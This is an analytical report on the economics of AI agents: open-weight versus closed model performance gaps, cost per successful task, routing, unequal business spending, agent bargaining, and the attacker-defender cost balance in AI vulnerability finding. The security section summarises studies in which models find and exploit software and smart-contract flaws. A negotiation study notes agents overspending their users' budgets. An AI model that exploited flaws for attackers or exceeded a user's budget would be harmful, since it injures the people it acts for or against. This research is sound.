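When Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its Intelligence Index in October, the gap between the best open-weight and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi scored 46 on the new version and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. One of Kimi's largest deficits is on Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the new tests, where it scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Tests with private questions or answers also make up 60% of the new index. Open-weight models lag closed ones by longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests that the private tests widen the gap, perhaps because developers can tune a model to a public test.

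A model's lag is the number of months since the leading models scored what it scores now, and its gap is the number of points by which they now lead it. When Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with a score of 65, the gap to Kimi's October score jumped from 12 points to 19, while Kimi's lag grew by one day. Buyers can use the lag to estimate roughly how long they will wait for today's best performance, and the gap to estimate roughly how much performance they give up until then.

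Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts the lag between open-weight and closed models into a difference in time horizon. It estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind and that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so closed agents can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If the best closed agent has a time horizon of 12 hours, the best open-weight agent's is about seven hours. Mozilla also found that the time horizon of open-weight models doubles faster, every 3.9 months.

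A single number doesn't show the large differences between kinds of work. These results come from Amazon (2026), which ran most of the tests itself and took others from independent leaderboards.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public coding test) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
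| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| Amazon's private tests of very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

On the very long tasks, Fable succeeds more than three times as often as Ergo, but someone who chose a model by the first two rows alone would see no reason to pay for a closed model.

Kimi also does less well in real use than on the public coding test. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it came first among open-weight models on Agent Arena but 13th overall. Agent Arena ranks agents by signs of success and failure in users' own sessions.

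### What does a tenth of the price buy?

Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task on Amazon's private software tasks. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that this is a tenth of what Opus 5.5 cost, which puts Opus at about $14. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks and Opus passed 85%. Each successful task therefore cost about $2.20 with Ergo and $16.50 with Opus, so Ergo was still about 7.5 times cheaper after accounting for its failures.

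Checking the results reduces Ergo's cost advantage much more. If a person has to check every attempt, Opus becomes cheaper per success once a check costs more than about $40, or 20 minutes at $120 an hour. This calculation favors Ergo because it assumes a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Amazon also chose the tasks, which come from its own businesses.

In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Bien reports a smaller saving from a small test. Bien had Ergo and Opus each turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, depending on how much text Amazon charged for storing, and Opus cost $1.04. Both finished in about 3.7 minutes. Ergo's result had 20 verified links and Opus's had 32, and only Opus asked whether to leave out a personal topic before writing about it. Bien thought Opus was worth the higher price for this job,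 though one run of each model can't show much about how they differ in general.

### Are open-weight models still the cheapest option?

Gundlach and colleagues plotted each model's error rate on GPQA Diamond against the cost of running the exam. In November 2025, among the models that no other model beat on both measures, most of the low- and mid-priced ones were open-weight, while those with the fewest errors were mostly closed.

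Cheap closed models have since taken over much of that range. In July 2026, ZURB noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched the open-weight model GLM on the Intelligence Index and cost about 21 cents per task. A Grok model cost more per output token than GLM but used about 14,000 tokens per task, a third of GLM's 43,000. In October, the best models with weights already available scored 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5's 36.

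Kimi is stronger than those models but not especially cheap. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean forum post, lists its price at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol has the same price and scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, 11 points higher than Kimi. A buyer with little money who only wants to use a good agent over the internet will often do better with a cheap closed model.

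Open weights also let customers keep their data on their own machines, modify the model and choose between competing hosts. Customers can keep using the model if its developer raises prices or withdraws it.

### What does it take to run one?

Downloading an open-weight model is free, but running a large one at a useful speed requires a computer that can hold all of its parameters in fast memory. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. TrustList's *Ergo* lists three versions, which take up 2.22 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 1.17 terabytes at 8 bits and 626 gigabytes at about 4 bits. Using fewer bits can make the model less accurate. Kimi has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits, according to 问舟.

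A high-end consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, it can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters, less than 4% of Ergo's size, with some room left for the text the model is processing. Models that small can still be very useful for narrow jobs. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal.

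Desktop computers with more memory cost thousands of dollars. Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026) prices a machine with 192 gigabytes at $6,799, or about $35 per gigabyte. At that rate, enough memory for the smallest version of Ergo would cost about $22,000, and enough for Kimi about $50,000. No single machine of this kind has that much memory, so the owner would have to link several. NVIDIA (2026) describes running very large models across eight of its desktop machines, and The Homelab Bench's *Amazon's 1.1T AI Model Runs on 8x NVIDIA GB10 Cluster (2025)* (2026) reports that Ergo ran on eight units with 128 gigabytes each.

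Home hardware is also slow. Ergo uses only 55 billion of its parameters for each token, but at 4 bits the computer must still read about 31 gigabytes from memory each time. A computer whose memory delivers 250 gigabytes per second can therefore generate at most eight tokens per second for one user. At that speed, the 50,000 output tokens in the hypothetical 50-step task would take an hour and three quarters. Amazon's servers, which generate more than 400 tokens per second, would take about two minutes. Linking several home machines can speed this up, but it costs more.

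Renting is much cheaper for most people. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists nine providers of Ergo, the cheapest of which charges $0.90 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens. At Amazon's slightly higher prices, the 50-step task costs about 50 cents, a tenth of the $4.98 it costs with Fable 5.2. The $22,000 for memory would pay for about 44,000 such tasks, or ten a day for 12 years.

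Fortune (2026) reports that companies often save money by running open-weight models on computing they pay for themselves instead of using the most advanced closed models. Gupta, in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, argues that hosting Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model, costs more but that businesses accept this to keep their data private. Ergo may also run more slowly outside Amazon, because Amazon optimised it for its own chips (Slashdot, *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, 2026).

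### Can many cheap attempts replace one strong attempt?

A cheap agent can make up for a low success rate by trying again, as long as checking the results costs almost nothing. Suppose a strong agent costs $26.54 per attempt, Fable 5.2's average on the Intelligence Index, and a weak agent costs a fiftieth as much, $0.53. Assume, for illustration, that the strong agent succeeds 60% of the time and the weak one 10%. The table uses the earlier formula for cost per success with checking.

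| Cost of checking one attempt | Strong agent, cost per success | Weak agent, cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $44 | $5.30 |
| $4.67 | $52 | $52 |
| $20 | $78 | $205 |

The weak agent needs ten attempts on average for each success, so its user pays for ten checks. It is cheaper overall only if each check costs less than $4.67. That pays for just over two minutes of work at $120 an hour, or 56 minutes at $5 an hour. Retrying with a cheap agent therefore makes more sense where wages are low.

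Automatic tests also make mistakes, and those mistakes matter more with a weak agent. Suppose a test accepts every correct result but also 5% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts by the weak agent, it accepts 100 correct results and 45 wrong ones, so 31% of the results the user gets are wrong. In 1,000 attempts by the strong agent, it accepts 600 correct results and 20 wrong ones, so about 3% are wrong.

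Retrying also doesn't help with tasks that the weak agent can never do. For the price of one strong attempt, a user can buy 50 weak ones. If each weak attempt had a 10% chance of success on every task, at least one of the 50 would succeed 99.5% of the time. But the agent could also average 10% by solving 20% of the tasks half the time and the rest never. Fifty attempts would then solve only that 20%, while a single strong attempt solves 60%.

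Users usually can't tell in advance which tasks are hopeless. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts will produce at least one success about 90% of the time. A user who pays $20 for each check and gives up after 22 failures has spent about $450 without a success. Benchmark averages don't help much in identifying hopeless tasks, because Ergo's 20.5% on very long tasks could come from occasional success on all of them or consistent success on a few.

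A compromise is to try the weak agent first and hand the tasks it fails to the strong one. Suppose the weak agent can solve only a fifth of the tasks and gets up to three attempts at each, while the strong agent has a 60% chance of success on every attempt. Compared with using the strong agent alone, this lowers the average cost of a finished task from $44 to $38 if checking each attempt is free, but raises it from $78 to $120 if each check costs $20. The saving is small even with free checks because more than four fifths of the tasks still go to the strong agent.

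### Routing between cheap and strong models

Routing can save more by splitting a single task, with a cheap model doing most of the steps and a strong one taking over when the cheap one gets stuck. It is hard to tell when that happens, because agents often keep spending on problems they can't solve, as Bai and colleagues found. Instead of relying on the agent to notice, the program running it can switch models when tests fail, when the agent repeatedly edits the same file or when it reaches a spending limit.

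Switching models also costs money because one model can't reuse text that another has cached. The table shows how much this matters for the 50-step task, using Amazon's prices for Ergo and Anthropic's for Fable 5.2. It assumes that every version takes 50 steps and that Amazon charges nothing extra for storing text.

| How the program divides the work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ergo does everything | $0.50 |
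| Fable does everything | $4.98 |
| Ergo does 40 steps, then Fable does the last 10 | $3.10 |
| Fable does every fifth step and its cached copy is still there | $3.01 |
| Fable does every fifth step but its cached copy has expired | $9.63 |
| Fable does every fifth step and sees only 10,000 tokens each time | $1.63 |

Handing over the last ten steps saves 38%. Fable then does only a fifth of the work but accounts for almost 90% of the bill, mainly because it has to read everything Ergo has done so far. If Fable's cached copy expires between calls, routing costs almost twice as much as using Fable alone. Sending Fable a short extract saves the most, but Fable may then miss the detail that explains why Ergo is stuck.

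These savings are calculated from list prices, and they disappear if the mixed agent fails more often. Martin's customer-support test measured both cost and quality, but it doesn't show how much switching models in the middle of a task would save. Its search chose one set-up for the whole job, and it changed the effort level and instructions as well as the model.

Routing is easiest to justify for repetitive work, because a team can test many ways of dividing the job and keep the one that works. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will spread mainly in this kind of repetitive automation. A person with one unfamiliar problem has no past runs to learn from, and may spend more finding a good way to divide the work than the strong agent would have cost.

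## Who gets the strongest agents, and what do the others lose?

A small share of companies, mostly in technology, buys most of the agent use sold to businesses. In October 2026, the heaviest-spending 1% of firms in one large American dataset spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median firm spent $16.32. It is less clear how much the others lose. That depends on whether they use agents to compete with the heavy spenders or only to do their own work.

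### How uneven is business spending?

Those figures come from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) and are based on card and bill payments by customers of Ramp, a corporate card company. Firms in the top 10% spent $801 per employee. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the data cover more than 70,000 US businesses, and even the top 1% spend less on AI per employee than half an engineer's typical salary.

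The 625-fold gap in AI spending per employee between the top 1% and the median firm exaggerates the difference in access. Ramp ranks firms by this spending, so the top group would be far above the median even if every firm could afford the same agents. TechInformed reports that the total also includes metered tokens and rented AI chips, so a start-up running an AI product for its customers can look like a company whose staff use agents all day. Kharazian describes the top 1% as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. He also estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

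For *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked US executives in March what their firms would spend on AI during 2026, including hardware, training and IT support. More than half expected to spend at most $200 per employee, close to Ramp's median of $196 a year at October's rate. The top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. Larger firms planned to invest the most. The average was $3,470 in professional and business services, compared with nearly $900 in manufacturing.

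Businesses spend most of this money on the strongest models. Kharazian found that Claude Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra accounted for 69.5% of spending in October. Because these models cost more per token, their share of tokens is smaller: 45% in September, down from a peak of 53% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Some businesses told Ramp they had made a cheaper model the default for all staff.

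### Companies that ration their own staff

Even companies that can pay for the strongest agents limit how much their employees use them. In the best-known example, Uber's chief technology officer told The Information in April 2026 that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year, according to *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026). Mills reports that the budget ran out in the first quarter, while Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget* says it ran out in the first four months. Uber had badly underestimated how much its staff would use agents, but that doesn't mean it could no longer afford them.

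Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, a spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The system sounded softer by August, when Medisetty (2026) wrote in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* that Uber wanted to avoid strict caps. Engineers get alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending, and a manager can move them to a higher tier.

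Other large companies have set limits too. Tesla planned a limit of $200 a week (PYMNTS, *Tesla Pumps Brakes on In-House AI Usage*, 2026). Meta and AT&T have capped staff use (Constantin, *Tokenminimizing*, 2026), and Apple lowered its existing cap in November (Tilo, *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap*, 2026). According to a leaked memo, Accenture centrally funds $29 of Claude use per person per month and charges anything above that to project budgets. Accenture denies this is a firm limit, and some employees had been spending up to $1,000 a month (Waterschoot, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, 2026).

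The table shows how many average Intelligence Index tasks these amounts would buy at October's list prices, which come to $13.04 a task for Claude Fable 5.1 and $1.27 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Monthly amount per employee | Tasks with Fable 5.1 | Tasks with GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| $10,200 (top 1% of firms) | 780 | 8,000 |
| $1,500 (Uber's June cap, for one tool) | 115 | 1,200 |
| $870 (Tesla's reported limit) | 67 | 690 |
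| $801 (top 10% of firms) | 61 | 630 |
| $29 (Accenture's central funding) | 2 | 23 |
| $16.32 (median firm) | 1 | 13 |

Under the June cap, an Uber engineer could spend up to 92 times as much on one tool as the median firm spends per employee on all AI.

Companies need limits even though tokens are getting cheaper, because use has grown faster than prices have fallen. Fortune (2026) cites the consultancy Bain's finding that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens companies used grew by 450%. Together, these changes would make the bill 2.75 times as large.

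Medisetty reports that Uber kept its total spending roughly stable from April, while weekly agent requests rose 9.4-fold between February and August. The cost per session for one model that Uber tracked throughout fell 52% from its peak in June. The company gave subagents a weaker model by default, set reasoning effort to medium and had agents compact their history when it reached 400,000 tokens. It also stopped loading descriptions of every tool into every session, which had added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to the first prompt.

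Medisetty thanks a core team of 32 people for this and related work. A small company could copy the simpler settings in an afternoon, but it couldn't spare that many people to look for the other settings.

### Individuals and countries

People without expensive plans have still gained a good deal from AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers, beyond what they paid. Over the previous year, the total had risen from $112 billion and the value to the median user had tripled. Most of the tools were free or nearly free. But the estimate covers generative AI in general, so it doesn't show how many people use agents or how good their agents are.

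Sharp and colleagues say that large-scale delegation of tasks to agents is mostly unmeasured. They want researchers to track agent use by income and location, and to compare free and premium agents on the same tests. Ramp, like Barrero and colleagues, covers only American businesses, so neither can show what people in poorer countries use or pay for.

People on low wages have to work far longer to pay for plans, as they do for tokens. A $200 monthly plan takes an hour and 40 minutes to pay for at $120 an hour, but 40 hours at $5 an hour. A $20 plan takes ten minutes at the higher wage and four hours at the lower one. Someone who earns $5 an hour and works full time would need more than seven weeks' pay to match Uber's monthly cap.

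Price hasn't kept people in poorer countries away from AI altogether. Sharp and colleagues note that ChatGPT has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, which they attribute partly to people being able to use it by writing in ordinary language. They expect broad access to basic agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. Governments could add to that inequality by allowing companies to export only weaker agents.

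### Why a gap in agents might matter

Sharp and colleagues argue that unequal access to agents could do more harm than unequal access to earlier tools, because agents act for their users and sometimes directly against other people's agents. Their argument has roughly three steps:

1. People and organisations with more money can use better agents, and more of them.
2. In a contest such as a negotiation, the result depends on how strong each side's agents are compared with the other's.
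3. The winners gain money, customers and data, which they can use to get still better agents, so the gap grows.

They present this as a risk, not a forecast, and expect some of the same forces to help small firms and poorer people catch up if good agents become cheap enough.

Prices clearly support the claim that money buys better agents, but the evidence that it already buys large numbers of agents working on their own is weaker. An agent that runs nonstop works more hours a week than four full-time employees combined, according to an estimate summarised by Stewart. If businesses mostly ran such agents, Sundays would account for about 14% of their token use, the same as any other day. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share was only 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025. Sunday's share of card payments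 was almost the same, at 6.5%. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

If that is right, a company's staff and its budget both limit how many agents it can use. But the Sunday figure is also consistent with a good deal of automation. At Uber, automated systems start a growing share of agent sessions, and many of those agents review code or fix failed tests. Engineers write less code at weekends, so even fully automatic reviewers would have less to review.

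### Do stronger agents get better deals?

Experiments suggest that people with weaker agents get worse deals and may not notice. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), language models haggled as buyers and sellers of consumer products. Some models got significantly better deals for their users than others. Agents also made expensive mistakes, such as spending more than their budget.

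In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell the employees' belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In some runs, Anthropic randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5 or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus got better prices by a few dollars per item, on deals that averaged about $22. People with the weaker agent generally didn't realise they had done worse, so they would have no reason to complain or pay for a better one. But these were colleagues trading cheap items, and a company negotiating with a stranger might behave quite differently.

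How well an agent does can depend on its instructions as well as the model. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for agents that then bargained on their behalf, and the results varied with who wrote the instructions.

### Losing money or falling behind

A person with a weak agent can fall behind and still be better off than before. Suppose two people bargain over a deal worth $100 to them jointly, and each gets $50. Agents then save them $20 of trouble, so the deal is worth $120. If the stronger agent is *r* times as strong as the weaker one, assume that the weaker side gets

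share = 1 / (1 + *r*)

This formula is only an illustration, since nobody has measured an agent's bargaining strength on such a scale.

| Strength of the stronger agent (*r*) | Weaker side gets | Change from $50 | Stronger side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | $60 | +$10 | $60 |
| 1.2 | $55 | +$5 | $65 |
| 1.4 | $50 | $0 | $70 |
| 2 | $40 | −$10 | $80 |

At a ratio of 1.2, both sides gain, but the stronger side gains three times as much. Above 1.4, the weaker side is worse off than if nobody had agents. The shares stay the same if both sides double the strength of their agents, so each may keep paying for upgrades that cancel out.

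Most agent work isn't a contest of this kind. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending he could assign to a department, and customer support for 13.3%. When a programmer fixes a bug with a cheap agent, the fix works just as well even if other people have better agents. The programmer's company may lose customers if a rival improves its product faster, but that loss is less direct than paying too much in a negotiation. Security is closer to a contest, because an attacker's gain is often the defender's loss.

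Companies could have an especially large advantage over their own customers. Sharp and colleagues worry that companies' agents will use hidden information and misleading offers on a scale no human sales team could match. Consumers could defend themselves with agents that compare prices and flag tricks. Finding a lower price elsewhere doesn't require outwitting anyone, so a cheap agent might do this well enough.

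### Do advantages compound?

A large firm can use its data to improve its agents, and better agents attract more customers, who produce more data. Sharp and colleagues suggest that this loop could strengthen firms that already dominate their markets. Larger firms can also use more agents to automate their own work and develop products faster. But cheap agents could also let a start-up do work that used to require a large staff.

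Ramp's spending data show little sign so far that the relative gap is widening. When Ramp first published spending per employee, the top 1% of firms spent $7,449 a month and the median firm $11.38, a ratio of about 655. By October both amounts had grown by around 40%, so the ratio had changed little, to 625. In dollars, the gap grew from about $7,400 to $10,200. The data cover only a few months and are noisy. The figure for the top 1% fell by 9.7% in August, and Ramp had revised July's figure up by several hundred dollars. The top group may also contain different firms each month, so a steady ratio doesn't show whether the same companies stay ahead.

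Evidence on growth fits the idea of compounding a little better. In *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, Kharazian (2026) linked spending and workforce records for more than 21,000 US firms and found that those that adopted AI increased employment by 10%. That is consistent with early adopters pulling ahead, but firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI, and a larger workforce doesn't necessarily mean a larger market share.

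Falling prices make it harder for an early lead to compound, because firms that wait can catch up cheaply. The leaders keep only what they gained in the meantime, which could be a lot if they won customers who rarely switch, but very little if they only finished some internal work sooner.

### What money doesn't explain

Some of the best evidence from workplaces suggests that AI narrows gaps between workers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that customer-support staff resolved 15% more problems per hour on average when an AI assistant suggested replies, and that the least experienced gained the most. Sharp and colleagues cite several studies with similar results but doubt that agents will have the same effect. An agent may do the whole job itself instead of helping a novice do it.

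AI advice can also widen gaps between people who have the same tool. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) gave small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI adviser. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results, while struggling owners did worse, a difference that the price of the model can't explain.

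How well a firm organises its records also affects what it gets from an agent. Uber built a searchable map of its code, data and teams with 24 million entries. In a demonstration that Medisetty describes, an engineer gave the same model the same question with and without the map. With the map, the agent found the right data table in 38 seconds. Without it, the agent searched for 20 minutes, started two subagents and wrongly concluded that no usable data existed. This is a single example chosen by the company, but it suggests that a firm with poor records could pay for the strongest agent and still get worse answers than a better-organised firm with a cheaper one.

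Some jobs don't need the strongest agent, and a company may lose nothing by using a cheaper model for customer service. Kharazian expects customer service to rely on cheaper and faster models. Its share of spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

Other companies can also stop an agent from doing its job, however much the user has paid for it. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. But many websites block agents or forbid them in their terms of service. Amazon sued to keep the AI company Perplexity's agent off its site, and a court granted a preliminary injunction, reasoning that an agent may need the website's permission as well as the user's. If other courts agree, shops could block agents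 that would help their customers find better prices.

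## Does the cost of agents favour attackers or defenders?

An attacker can use agents to find one flaw in a piece of software fairly cheaply, but finding and repairing all the flaws is still expensive. The cost favours defenders mainly when one organisation does this work for many users and finishes before attackers have an equally good agent.

An example with invented numbers shows the imbalance. Suppose an agent can scan one software component, such as a library that other programs rely on, for $1,000, and 5% of components contain a flaw the agent can find. An attacker who needs one flaw will scan 20 components on average and spend $20,000. A defender responsible for 500 components has to scan all of them, which costs $500,000.

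In general, if a scan costs *c*, a share *p* of components has a flaw and the defender has *N* components, then

attacker's expected cost = *c* / *p*

defender's cost = *N* × *c*

The defender pays *N* × *p* times as much as the attacker, or 25 times as much in this example, because the defender has to find every flaw and the attacker needs only one. *N* × *p* is also the number of flaws the defender can expect to find, so both sides pay the same $20,000 per flaw.

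The attacker's $20,000 is an average. Twenty scans have a 64% chance of finding at least one flaw, and it takes 45 scans to reach 90%, so an attacker with a small budget may well find nothing.

Cheaper inference cuts the attacker's and the defender's costs by the same proportion. If the price of a scan falls 13-fold, the attacker pays about $1,500 and the defender about $38,500. The lower price also makes more targets worth attacking. A criminal who expects to make $5,000 from a flaw would lose money at the old price and make a profit at the new one.

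### What helps the defender

A repair to a shared library protects everyone who uses it. If 1,000 companies use the same 500 components and each scans them separately, they spend $500 million in total. If they split the cost of one scan, each pays $500, a fortieth of what the attacker expects to spend. But if the attacker finds a flaw first, it may work against all 1,000 companies.

Defenders also make attacks more expensive by scanning first. The table shows roughly what the attacker in the example must spend after the defender repairs some of the flaws.

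| Share of flaws already repaired | Components still flawed | Attacker's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $20,000 |
| 50% | 2.5% | $40,000 |
| 80% | 1% | $100,000 |
| 95% | 0.25% | $400,000 |

Access to the strongest agents matters most here. If a defender can only afford an agent that finds half of the flaws, the attacker's costs merely double. The last flaws are presumably the hardest to find, so defenders need the best agent to raise the attacker's costs the most.

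After the first full scan, a defender can save money by scanning only what has changed. If 25 of the 500 components change in a month, scanning them costs $25,000. But a new model may find flaws that the old one missed, so the defender needs another full scan after each big improvement in models.

Defenders have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the finished program, which is harder to read. This advantage is shrinking because AI is getting better at turning finished programs back into readable code, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). With open-source software, attackers have the source code too.

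### What it has cost to find flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, is one of the few sources that cover repairs as well. In the final in August 2025, seven teams entered automated systems that had to find and repair flaws planted in widely used open-source software. DARPA reported an average cost of $152 per task. Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that has survived years of review, and the models the teams used are now more than a year old.

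Anthropic published figures for a much stronger model in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a serious flaw that was 27 years old. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic pointed out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The cost of finding the flaw therefore includes the other runs, as it does in the model above.

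Prices have fallen since then. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. The same number of tokens would now cost under $6,400, though Mythos 5.2 may use more or fewer tokens for the same work.

Anthropic's study of smart contracts from December 2025 fits the model almost exactly. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, so the value of a flaw is easy to measure. In a simulation, GPT-5 scanned 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, at an average of $1.22 each. It found two that an attacker could have robbed, so *c* was $1.22 and *p* was 0.07%. Finding each flaw cost $1,738, and the average theft would have brought in $1,847, for a profit of $109 per flaw.

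At a thirteenth of that inference price, the attacker would spend about $134 to steal the same $1,847. But the owner of a single contract could have checked it for $1.22, because they don't have to search thousands of contracts for a weak one. So defence is cheap for someone with little software to protect, if they know to check it. Newer models also find more weaknesses. By mid-2026, Mythos Preview had reportedly exploited every contract it was tested on in Anthropic's benchmark of 405 contracts that criminals had attacked.

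The largest defensive effort so far is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Anthropic had offered them up to $100 million in free usage. If they used all of it and spent nothing else on inference, each flaw cost about $10,000 to find. This very rough estimate suggests that the $20,000 in the model is not absurd for important software.

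### Does a bigger budget find more?

An agent with more tokens to spend gets further, but each extra dollar buys less progress. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on a simulated company network, where an agent has to complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In a March 2026 paper, AISI reported that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a ceiling.

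A run with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* If the cost rises in proportion to the tokens, the 59% improvement costs about $77 more. Most companies and criminals could afford many times that amount.

But more tokens don't always help, so a person who can afford only weaker models may not be able to make up the difference with longer runs. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. On a different AISI exercise, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

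Larger budgets can also improve a model's test results. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of a study by Lyptus Research, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours on security tasks, which rose to 10.5 hours when researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens. A defender who judges the threat from cheap test runs could therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker can do with the same model.

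Diminishing returns probably help attackers more than defenders. An attacker with no particular target can spend a little on each of many systems and move on whenever the agent gets stuck. Someone defending one system has to keep paying for the later, less productive tokens.

AISI's exercises leave out several things that would make a real attack more expensive. The networks contain known weaknesses, nobody defends them, and the agent is not penalised for setting off an alert.

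### The rest of the defender's bill

Finding a flaw helps a defender only once someone has checked the report, written and tested a fix, and installed it on the affected machines. People still do much of this work, so its cost doesn't fall with token prices.

The table adds labour, at $120 an hour, to the earlier example. The assumptions are that the scans produce 100 reports, of which 25 are real, that each report takes four hours to check, and that each repair takes 40 hours to write and test.

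| Cost | At today's price | If inference is 13 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning 500 components | $500,000 | $38,500 |
| Checking 100 reports | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Writing and testing 25 repairs | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Defender's total | $668,000 | $206,500 |
| Attacker's expected scanning cost | $20,000 | $1,540 |

With labour included, cheaper inference shifts the balance towards the attacker. The defender saves far more money, but its bill goes from 33 to 134 times the attacker's. The table slightly overstates the attacker's advantage because it leaves out the work an attacker has to do after finding a flaw. Agents can also write repairs, as DARPA's competition showed, but a person usually has to approve a change to software that millions of people use.

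Volunteers often check the security reports for open-source software. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In July 2025, he wrote that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each to check, and that only about 5% of that year's reports had been genuine. At those rates, curl's volunteers spent at least 30 hours checking reports for every real flaw, which would cost $3,600 at $120 an hour. Many of the bad reports were pasted from an AI model's output, which probably cost a few cents per report.

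The project stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026. By April, Stenberg said that fewer reports were junk and many were very good, but there were so many that handling them took hours every day. When people use better agents to find and report flaws, the maintainers avoid some checking but have more real flaws to repair.

The number of repairs has grown sharply. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws disclosed each month by 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the developers of Linux. The monthly record was about 490 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The total reached about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. Some of the increase comes from people searching harder, so it doesn't measure how much better the models have become. The count also omits flaws that people have found but not yet disclosed.

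In October, Microsoft's monthly update alone fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the repairs, including those that have never run an agent. A company affected by 2% of the serious flaws in Epoch AI's count would have had about ten to deal with in the old record month and 50 in July. Clyde &amp; Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) notes that many organisations already had a backlog of repairs and depended on old systems and complex supply chains.

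### Installing repairs in a hurry

An update can break the system it is supposed to protect, so companies like to test updates first. Suppose each untested update has a 1% chance of causing an outage. A company that installs ten a month can expect an outage about every ten months, or about every two months if it installs 50. It can avoid some of these outages by testing the updates first, but its systems stay exposed to attack during the tests.

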